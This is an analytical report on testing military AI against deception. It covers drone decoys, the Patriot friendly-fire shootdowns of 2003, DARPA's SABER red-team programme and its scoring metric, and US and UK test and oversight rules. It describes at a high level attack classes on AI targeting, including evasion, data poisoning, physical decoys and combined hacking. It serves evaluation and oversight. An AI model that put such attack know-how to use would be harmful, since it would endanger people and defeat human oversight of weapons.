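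Officials' motives can affect what they report. The Ukrainians who discussed the Excalibur assessments with the Washington Post hoped to draw attention to their army's needs, which gave them a reason to emphasise failures. A senior American defence official told the same newspaper that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes supplied solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Both accounts may be accurate, but the Ukrainian case is stronger because it included a count and an admission of the count's weaknesses.

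Many failures also have several causes, as in the earlier example of jamming followed by low cloud. Even the record for Excalibur, a relatively simple case with one standard shell, known coordinates and thousands of shots, mixes the effects of jamming with those of programming errors and bad target data.

### Deceiving the whole chain

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (October 2026), Maurin extends the argument beyond single drones, drawing on experience in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. Maurin uses "mass autonomous warfare" to mean fighting dominated by advanced technology and unmanned aircraft. The essay builds on a Small Wars Journal article in which Turner Shaw (2026) argues that small units can no longer simply hide from so many sensors and should train to control what the enemy sees. Maurin agrees, and adds that deception now has to work on the entire automated chain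 of sensing, classification and decision, not only on the enemy commander.

The essay opens in January 2025, when Maurin's command post didn't know whether Ukrainian soldiers still held a trench. Maurin pretended to be inside it and called for help on a channel that the Russians were known to monitor. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed that the Russians held the trench.

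Maurin would judge a deception by whether the enemy spends more responding to a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether it gives the deceiver freedom of action. The main example is Russia's use of unarmed drones, which fly alongside armed ones and carry a reflector that makes them look similar on radar. According to media reports, they have made up half of some attacks. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A $1 million missile therefore costs at least 100 times as much as the decoy. Ukraine has since built an interceptor drone that costs $2,500, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy. Cheaper interceptors can thus remove the decoy's cost advantage even if defenders still can't tell decoys from armed drones.

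Maurin openly acknowledges that the trench account involves people, not automated classifiers, and describes the effect on classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also discloses having founded a company that develops decoys, which is a further reason to want evidence for the proposal.

Maurin expects a new false signature to work until systems trained on confirmed examples learn to recognise it, which matches what the experts say about stripes. Maurin also suggests that a decoy the system rejects may still use up the classifier's capacity. That seems doubtful for a camera drone, because its model processes every frame, whether it shows a decoy or an empty field. An analyst who has to check each detection does run out of time, so the idea works better against a targeting chain that includes people than against the fully automated one the essay describes.

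The radio call also worked because Maurin could see the Russians react. A drone that flies past a mannequin shows no visible reaction, so the deceiver may keep setting out mannequins for months after an update has made them useless.

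## Official tests, inquiries and red teams

Unlike analysts who have only battlefield video, official investigators can question the crew and read the weapon's records after an accident, and in a test they know how many attempts were made. Most of what they have published concerns systems that failed without enemy interference. These failures are the baseline for a red team, which has to show that its attacks do more damage than bad weather, a new camera angle or a broken radio would.

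### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its missiles can shoot down those that look hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Another battery wrongly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery but hit nobody. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same weeks, and an official review called the system a "substantial success".

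The Tornado case has the most public detail. On 22 March, a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. People had programmed the criteria for this classification, so no learned model was at fault. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the criteria were wide, that the rules of engagement were not robust enough, and that the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which replies to coded radio signals from friendly forces, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power but seemed to the crew to be working normally.

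Wide hand-written criteria have the same effect as a low detection threshold. The system identifies more missiles, but it also mistakes more aircraft that fly similarly for missiles.

American and British investigators agreed on the events but stressed different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the failed equipment led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry, as summarised by the UK Ministry of Defence, also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation. The difference matters for prevention because a crew that can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft will be just as dangerous the next time a transponder breaks.

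"Autonomous" here probably means that the battery was working alone, without other units that might have recognised the Tornado, because FlightGlobal connects the word with the battery's communications equipment. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, was concerned with a different kind of autonomy. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. A working radio link would end the battery's isolation but would not give its operators a greater part in those choices.

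More human control would have helped only if the operators had been ready for it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Mistakes this rare are also hard to find by testing. If the software misclassifies one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft that pass, it will make about two such mistakes in a war with 20,000 friendly passes. A test with 500 friendly passes would have a 95 per cent chance of finding none. Live flights on that scale are expensive, which is one reason the later evaluation of whole Patriot battalions relied on simulators that could fill the radar picture with targets and friendly aircraft.

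Besides the lack of testing, a known weakness in Patriot had not been robustly fixed before three people died. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. By December 2004, the U.S. Army (2004) said that lessons from the war had already improved Patriot's performance through changes to hardware, software and tactics.

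### A model that was confidently wrong

Learned models can fail in a similar way when conditions change. In December 2021, Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental US Air Force target recognition model. He said the model was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

Simpson's figure of 90 per cent was the model's confidence, not its measured accuracy, although people often describe this as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 per cent.

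Simpson blamed the training data. The developers had trained the model on a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant, then gave it pictures from another sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly above. At least three things changed at once (the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles), so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. But a model can clearly lose most of its usefulness without anybody attacking it. Testing this one on a few hundred labelled pictures from the new angle would have exposed the problem.

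Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance pictures, is the other much-quoted case. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven's software about 60 per cent. The software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. People see less in snow too, so a fair comparison would need the analysts' score in the same weather. A single percentage also doesn't separate tanks the software missed from other objects it mistook for tanks, and those mistakes have different consequences.

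Both results come from models that are several generations old, and neither seems to have had a public official update. They are still useful as a warning against attributing errors to the wrong cause. If snow alone can halve a model's accuracy, a red team that tests its camouflage on a snowy day and compares the result with a sunny day will credit the camouflage with errors caused by the snow.

### From GARD to SABER

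DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, was already funding work on deliberate attacks through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which began around 2020. GARD's teams developed defences against evasion and poisoning. They also released public software, including a test platform called Armory, so that developers could attack their own models and compare defences. The programme mostly dealt with models and data sets, and did not settle how an attack would affect a vehicle on a battlefield.

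In the call for proposals for its SABER programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA argues that earlier experiments usually gave the attacker perfect control of the input and full knowledge of the model. It therefore treats their results as "a large upper bound" on what an attack can do, and considers it an open question whether attacks would reach that bound in practice. On the programme page, DARPA adds that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

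The Mojave trial, where patches that worked in software did nothing outdoors, fits this premise well. But the upper bound holds at best for one attack at a time. An enemy who hacks a supplier, studies the stolen model and then paints a truck combines three steps that laboratories usually test separately, and the combination might do more than any one alone. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, similarly says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks.

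SABER's red team will therefore combine physical objects, computed attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA wants to test whether a team with these tools assesses a system better than one without them.

These efforts are modeled on ordinary cybersecurity. Bastian's (2025) slides for potential bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, list six established phases of military cyber testing, ending with an adversarial assessment of the whole system. They show only three phases for AI, ending with finding isolated weaknesses. The Pentagon also had no suitable test ground and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team. "It's been overly focused on the model," Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, when the sensors, the data and the links between them are also open to attack.

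### Two vehicles, eight experiments

SABER lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. Owners provide existing vehicles for testing, and the red team tries to make the vehicles fail by interfering with their AI.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a mission, such as reconnaissance or a strike |
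| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser scanner, radar | Optical camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Approach to the red team's position | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

The last row may matter as much as the sensors. The radar simulations showed that an attack does much worse when it has to work from every direction than when it has to work from only one known direction. If the red team slows the ground vehicle but can't stop the drone, this is one explanation to check before concluding that the drone has better AI.

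Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The other three show how much the new tools add.

The red team will also work with different amounts of knowledge. DARPA promises white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The last presumably means the team can't even query the model. According to the call for proposals, the team won't be given passwords or model parameters beforehand, so at least some of the time it will have to break in first.

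Comparing attacks that use the model's parameters with attacks that have only hidden-box access could be the most useful comparison in the programme. RAND found that secrecy barely protected a simple image model, but nobody has published the same comparison for a moving vehicle with several sensors. If the attacks work almost as well without the parameters, armies should worry less about captured drones and more about retraining. Encrypting the model is very useful if the attacks become much less effective.

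DARPA told bidders that the red team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors, so defeating one sensor may not be enough. This requirement is harder to meet than those in any of the outdoor trials of printed patterns.

SABER also includes a working copy of the process that collects data and retrains the model. DARPA's example is poisoned data that makes a model worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. The agency promises to test poisoned data, but doesn't guarantee that the vehicle's owners will train on everything the red team plants. This seems right, because an attacker would also have to get the data past the people who check it.

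Finally, a person supervises the vehicle and can step in, which the military calls having a "human on the loop". The red team's result depends on what that person decides as well as how the machine behaves. Given what happened with Patriot, it would be worth recording what the supervisors had trained for, because an engineer who has spent the week waiting for an attack will probably notice more than a tired soldier who has never seen one.

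SABER's red team may hack into a vehicle to reach its AI, but not to take over the steering directly. The programme therefore measures the extra risk that AI adds, and a vehicle that does well could still be easy to hijack by ordinary means. SABER covers only models that classify or detect things, not language models, and it assumes that each vehicle operates alone rather than in a swarm.

The same government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates them. It has an interest in finding weaknesses, which is useful in a red team but less ideal for deciding how serious those weaknesses are.

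### Contracts, and no results so far

At least three companies have SABER contracts. BAE Systems received $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4,699,075 the same day, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, since Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more awards might follow.

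That headline is misleading. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that making the vehicles more robust is outside its scope, so someone else will have to fund any fixes. The red team will, however, share what it learns with the vehicles' owners. Kitware likewise promises techniques to protect against attacks in its announcement, but then explains that it is developing attacks.

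DARPA had planned to start the programme in early November 2025. According to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, which matches the programme's planned length. If the timetable follows those dates, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and the first three ground experiments would have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would begin in March 2027.

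No results from any of them seem to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA's public position is therefore still that the operational risks are largely unknown, and nobody outside the programme can tell whether the first experiments have changed it.

### How the score works

DARPA will judge the red team by a single number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

ARTE = 1 / (*w*ₚ*P* + *w*ₜ*T* + *w*꜀*C*)

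*P* is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps during an attack. If a drone completes 80 per cent of its missions without an attack and 40 per cent with one, *P* is 40/80 = 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The three weights *w* add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. A damaging, quick and cheap attack has low values of *P*, *T* and *C*, which give it a high score. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that has no effect and takes the maximum time and cost.

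(Bastian's slides muddle this slightly, by giving the drone's failure rate as the measure under attack. In the example, that would make *P* equal to 60/80, or 0.75, and a more damaging attack would raise it and so lower the score. The definition in the call for proposals must be the intended one.)

The ranking of attacks can depend heavily on the weights given to performance loss, speed and cost. Suppose attack A leaves the vehicle with a fifth of its performance but is slow and expensive, while attack B leaves it with half and costs very little.

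| | *P* | *T* | *C* | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Attack B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

With equal weights, A scores 1/[(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3] = 2.0 and B scores 1/[(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3] = 4.3, so B looks more than twice as effective. With a weight of 0.8 on performance, A scores 1/(0.16 + 0.05 + 0.08) = 3.4 and B scores 1/(0.40 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.4. If time and cost share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than B when performance has a weight above about 0.65.

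Either order is reasonable. An enemy with one bridge to protect might well pay for A, while one with a thousand trucks would need B. DARPA says the metric should encourage a range of workable solutions, and plans to adjust the weights for each exercise. But because the weights can differ, a 3 on the ground vehicle doesn't mean the same thing as a 3 on the drone, and scores mean very little unless the weights are given too.

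DARPA's targets are for the score to rise 10 per cent above the baseline by the second experiment, 20 per cent by the third and 40 per cent by the last. The score can rise without any increase in damage. With equal weights, the red team could meet the final target just by cutting attack A's cost from 0.8 to 0.37, even if the vehicle performed exactly as before.

The slides also call the inverse of the score "a proxy measure for operational security risk". Taken literally, this is backwards. With equal weights, the inverse is 0.5 for attack A and 0.23 for attack B, so attack B gets the lower "risk" even though it has the higher effectiveness score. The inverse makes more sense as a measure of how hard the vehicle is to attack.

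### What the score leaves out

Most seriously, the score leaves out harm to the wrong people. Suppose one attack makes a drone lose its target and fly home, and another makes it strike a bus. If both cut completed missions from 80 to 40 per cent, *P* is 0.5 for each, and at the same cost and speed they get the same score. An attack on a ground vehicle scores higher if low confidence makes the vehicle slow down than if the vehicle drives into a crowd at full speed with high confidence.

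Patriot would have the same problem, because a measure that counted only intercepted missiles would have recorded nine successes in 2003 and omitted the three deaths.

The score also doesn't show how well the vehicle performed before the attack. A model that finds 60 tanks in 100 on a clear day and 30 under attack has a *P* of 0.5. So does one that finds 30 in snow and 15 under attack, though few commanders would want to use the second model even when it isn't under attack. Readers need the two original figures as well as their ratio.

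It also doesn't include any measure of statistical uncertainty. If a drone completed 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 8 of 20 with one, the best estimate of *P* would be 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. That uncertainty is larger than most of the improvements DARPA wants. A week is a short time to test a vehicle at four levels of access, with and without attacks, in varying weather.

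A high score also doesn't show whether an enemy would choose to use the attack. The formula counts time and money, which most academic papers don't, but it doesn't compare a computed pattern with a tarpaulin or a smoke grenade unless the red team tests those too.

### What outsiders can't check

Much of SABER is secret. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance of SECRET or above. Researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, and the guide to what is classified goes only to eligible organisations that ask for it.

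Withholding these details makes sense because a detailed account of how to stop an American ground vehicle would be very useful to an adversary, and the owners may need months to repair a weakness. But outsiders then cannot check the weights, the number of runs, the conversion of dollars and hours into *C* and *T*, or how well the vehicle performed before anyone attacked it. Each of these could change the ranking of two attacks or turn a poor result into a respectable one.

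Selective publication would be harder to notice. If DARPA approved a paper about an attack that failed and held back three about attacks that worked, readers could underestimate the risk even if every published sentence were true. They could overestimate it if only the impressive attacks were published.

The Patriot inquiries show that investigators can publish some findings while keeping the details secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but the board said in its public summary that the system had too much autonomy and identified friendly aircraft poorly. SABER could similarly publish the number of missions completed with and without an attack, the number of runs and any strikes on the wrong object, without describing how any attack worked.

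## How assessment of weapon AI should differ from general AI assessment

Most methods for assessing AI were developed for software that people use on computers and phones. The simplest is the benchmark, a fixed set of pictures or questions with known answers. Developers run a model on it and report the share it gets right, so it is easy to compare two models. In chatbot red teaming, people or other models write prompts to try to get the chatbot to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. The testers use the same text box as a real attacker, can make thousands of attempts a day and see immediately which ones worked.

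MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking, ATLAS lists attackers' aims ("tactics") and the ways of achieving each one ("techniques"), with case studies from real incidents and red-team exercises. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by type, whereas ATLAS organises them by stage, from first reconnaissance to final damage. A tester can use it to trace how a break-in at a supplier could lead to a drone ignoring a painted truck. But ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely a step is to succeed against a particular weapon, or how much harm would follow.

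In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a weakness tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes the finding, so that users can protect themselves and other makers can check their own products.

All four methods are useful for assessing weapons. An army can use a benchmark to reject a poor recognition model before paying for a test flight. But a high benchmark score is only weak evidence that the whole weapon will work, because several other parts can fail and an enemy will be trying to make them fail.

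### The mission as the unit of test

Suppose a drone has to reach an area, find a truck there, identify it correctly and hit it. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier stages have succeeded.

| Stage | No attack | Attack on identification | Attack on navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Find the truck | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Identify it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
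| Hit it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole mission | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

If the stages are independent, the chance of success is the product of the four numbers, so without an attack it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58. An attack that cuts identification to 0.5 lowers the chance of success to 0.32. An attack that cuts navigation to 0.3 lowers it to 0.19, but testing only the recognition model would not reveal this drop because the model would still score 0.9.

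By the same arithmetic, better searching would help more than better recognition. Perfect searching would raise the unattacked mission's chance of success from 0.58 to 0.73, while a perfect recogniser would raise it to only 0.65.

American test policy already takes this view. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists what tests of the model alone "may" include. When the model is tested inside the complete system, testers "must" evaluate how it interacts with the other components and the crew, and the consequences of its errors.

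### When stages fail together

The independence assumption is convenient but usually wrong. Suppose half of the missions fly in clear weather, where the four probabilities are 0.98, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.98. The other half fly under low cloud, where they are 0.82, 0.65, 0.82 and 0.82. The averages are still 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, but now 89 per cent of the clear-weather missions succeed and 36 per cent of those under cloud, which gives 63 per cent overall.

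The shared cause raises the overall success rate above 0.58, because several failures now fall on the same flights and a drone can be lost only once. But an enemy can choose the conditions it operates in. If it moves trucks only under low cloud, the drone succeeds about a third of the time.

A backup is less useful when it can fail from the same cause as the method it backs up. If two navigation methods each fail on 10 per cent of flights, independently, both fail on 1 per cent. If the same thing causes every failure of both, they fail together on 10 per cent, and the second method adds weight without making a total loss of navigation less likely.

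Deception can also make an error in one stage cause an error in the next. A drone that follows a false satellite position to the wrong valley may mistake something there for a truck. Testers will miss this if they measure navigation and recognition separately and multiply the success rates. They need to test complete flights and record which stage failed each time, the weather and any interference.

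### Strikes on the wrong target

Mission success, like DARPA's score, does not measure harm to the wrong people. Suppose 100 drones face the attack on identification. By the figures above, 72 reach the area and find the truck, 36 identify it correctly and 32 hit it, a success rate of 0.32. If the enemy has only hidden the truck from the model, the other 36 that found it may all fly on without harming anyone. If the enemy has drawn them to some other object, up to 36 will attack that object and about 32 will hit it, but the success rate will still be 0.32.

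The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, uses the term "unintended engagement" for damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend as targets. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes.

A test report should give strikes on wrong targets their own rate, both per launch and per attack carried out. It should also count decoys separately from protected people and objects, because killing the passengers on a bus is far worse than wasting a drone on a plywood launcher. The test range must include things the weapon must not hit, since a recogniser that can't tell a tank from a bus would hit no wrong targets on a range with only tanks. The success rate and the wrong-target rate must come from the same detection threshold. Otherwise, a developer could make both look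 better by using a low threshold for the first and a high one for the second.

### What the enemy knows and can put in place

A chatbot's tester has roughly the same access as its attacker, but a weapon's tester has to imitate enemies with different levels of access. For a drone, these include an enemy who has only seen it fly past, one who has recovered a wreck and one who has stolen the model file. DARPA's SABER programme varies its red team's access in this way.

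Testers need more access to the system than any of these enemies would normally have. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to seek contracts that give them the developer's training data, the model's structure and its trained parameters. This is sensible, because a red team has only a few weeks to find attacks that an enemy could spend years developing. The red team's report should state which attacks needed that access, so that readers don't mistake the worst case for the usual one.

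Assessors should start by assuming that the enemy will capture at least one of the weapons. If 5 per cent of a type of drone come down in a condition worth studying, the chance that the enemy has at least one after 100 launches is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. An army in a war like Ukraine's can launch 100 drones in a day. Assessors should therefore test how much the enemy can learn from a usable wreck, how long an attack based on it takes to build, and whether new software can reach the other drones before then.

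The red team also has to carry out its attack physically. It should make the object from materials an enemy would have, put it in place in the time a crew would have, and leave it out in the rain. Testing with an edited picture skips this work. The record should include the hours spent and, for comparison, the hours needed to use a net or a smoke grenade.

Testers should run all the weapon's sensors together and measure how an attack affects the combined decision. An attack that fools the camera does not change that decision if the thermal sensor overrides it. Testers should also repeat the tests with some sensors switched off, since jamming, mud and breakage will disable sensors in service. A weapon with four sensors has 11 combinations to test with none, one or two missing.

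### The software that actually flies

Developers usually train a model on large computers and then shrink it to fit the weapon. For example, storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts a 25-million-parameter model from 100 megabytes to 25. This rounds the parameters, which can change the model's outputs, especially those near the detection threshold. The Department of Defense manual therefore tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model. A benchmark run on the original model doesn't measure these effects.

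The test should also measure how fast the AI processes pictures, using the final file on the final computer with every other program running. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers one metre between pictures if its computer processes 30 a second, but three metres if the computer is hot or overloaded and processes only 10.

The test should also be closed-loop, because tests on stored pictures leave out the kind of feedback that FlyTrap exploited. After a few missed detections, the drone may turn until the target leaves the frame, which makes a brief error permanent. A drone that keeps going can instead get closer, see more detail and recover.

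A test result applies only to the version of the weapon that was tested. The manual notes that training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models, and the National Academies warn that even a sensor software update can shift the data enough to matter. New enemy camouflage has a similar effect, even if the weapon stays the same. The manual calls for a monitoring plan that identifies changes that require more tests, and for a way to return to an earlier version if the new one does not work as intended.

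Full retesting after every change would be impractical. An army that updates its software every two weeks and flies 30 missions to test each update would need 780 test flights a year. A workable compromise is to run every update automatically on stored recordings and in a simulator, and to fly a few missions to check that the simulator still matches real flights. The army would then repeat the full trial only after a new sensor, a new model or an unfamiliar enemy tactic. The stored recordings must include past failures, because retraining on new camouflage can bring back errors that earlier training had fixed.

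If developers see the results on hidden test pictures after each of 26 updates and keep the versions that did best, the hidden set gradually becomes training data, even though the developers never see the pictures. The Department of Defense manual partly addresses this by requiring an independent test set that developers never receive and by letting the set grow over time.

### Who should hear about a weakness

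Publishing a weakness after 90 days makes sense for a phone, because its owner can install the fix. Publishing a weakness in a weapon would inform the enemy, and a drone already crated near the front may not get the fix for months. But keeping the weakness completely secret could leave others unaware that they need to fix it, since other units may fly the same model, allies may have bought it, and another supplier may have started from the same public software.

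A restricted version of disclosure would notify all of these users and set a deadline for the repair. If the fault is in public software, the finder could report it to its maintainers without mentioning the weapon. Congress has been considering similar measures. Both chambers' drafts of the next defence bill included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual National Defense Authorization Act.

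### Thirty flights without a failure

After a trial of 30 flights with no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.095. For any trial of *n* flights without failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 flights without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one of the 30 flights fails, the upper limit rises to about 15 per cent.

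The limit also applies only if future flights meet the same mixture of conditions as those in the trial. If ten of the flights took place in clear weather, ten in rain and ten in snow, the failure rate in snow alone could be as high as 26 per cent. An enemy who finds a condition that the testers left out will try to make every future flight take place in it.

Better planning can reduce the number of flights needed to find some failures. Four conditions with three settings each, such as weather, height, type of target and kind of interference, make 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen flights are enough to include every pair of settings from different conditions once, such as snow with jamming. The manual recommends methods of this kind, called combinatorial testing. They are good at exposing failures that two conditions cause together, but one flight per pair isn't enough to estimate how often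 those failures happen.

Simulators can provide thousands of runs, but their value depends on whether they reproduce the real failure. A simulator in which printed patches worked as well as digital ones would have given badly wrong results for the Jeep in the Mojave. The Pentagon's test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components. So a buyer will nearly always have to accept some risk that no trial has measured, and the report should state how large that risk could be.

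### What the rules required in December 2026

On paper, American policy covers much of this. The manual has been in force since 9 December 2024, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries into 2026, gives the same date for the manual's parent instruction. The manual puts attacks on AI under "live fire" testing, which examines whether a system survives enemy action, and requires that testing to include poisoning, evasion, extraction and the querying of models, but it sets no pass mark. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, so it would not cover a flight controller trained that way, though it would normally cover a drone's recognition model.

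The current public version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As quoted by the National Academies, it has the Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluate weapons under that office's oversight in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". This applies to drones on the oversight list, whether they lock on to a target chosen by a person or choose their own.

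Senior officials must normally approve fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, as Basumallik and colleagues explain.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check whether a revision has replaced it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complains that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

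Section 1513 of the 2026 act also requires a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning and tampering, and the Pentagon must apply it to contractors. The Pentagon had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. Section 1533 requires a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028.

Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means a system with at least 500 users a year inside the department, excluding anything still in research or testing. That threshold fits office software, but a recognition model in a weapon that only 50 specialists operate could fall below it, even though one of its errors may matter more than thousands of errors in a program that summarises emails.

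The act also bans AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, with exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban closes one route for a backdoor, but the models the Pentagon buys still need to be examined.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's June draft would write the directive's review process into law, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also require the test director to ensure that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". The same article reports that the Pentagon had asked to cut that director's budget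 by two-thirds, which would leave far fewer people to do the added work.

The House committee's draft would have extended the directive to software that helps plan missions and choose targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That extension fits the argument for testing whole missions, since a planning error can send a working drone to the wrong target.

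None of this was law by 8 December 2026, and the June proposals will have no legal force unless the final act includes them. On that date the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported separate House and Senate versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on cyber hardening of weapons, a trial of automated data security for AI, and test corridors for small drones.

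Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to military AI in general, from planning to disposal, and makes named senior people answerable for the risks. The American manual is more useful to testers deciding which attacks to try, while JSP 936 is more useful to officials deciding who may accept the remaining risk.

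Legal review is a separate check. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to the protocol to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States isn't, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Among other things, the lawyers must establish whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target, which requires knowing the wrong-target rate in the conditions where the weapon is expected to be used.

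If jamming covers the whole front, expected use includes jamming, so results from a test range without it don't show how well the weapon will perform. An update that changes what the model accepts as a target arguably also calls for a new legal review. Few legal offices could complete one every two weeks, so the first review would have to set limits within which developers may change the software without another review.

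### Can a supervisor notice in time?

All of these American texts rely on human judgement. The directive requires "appropriate levels" of it, which doesn't mean manual control. Basumallik and colleagues cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who reads the requirement as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The Senate draft goes further and would require that a person be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it.

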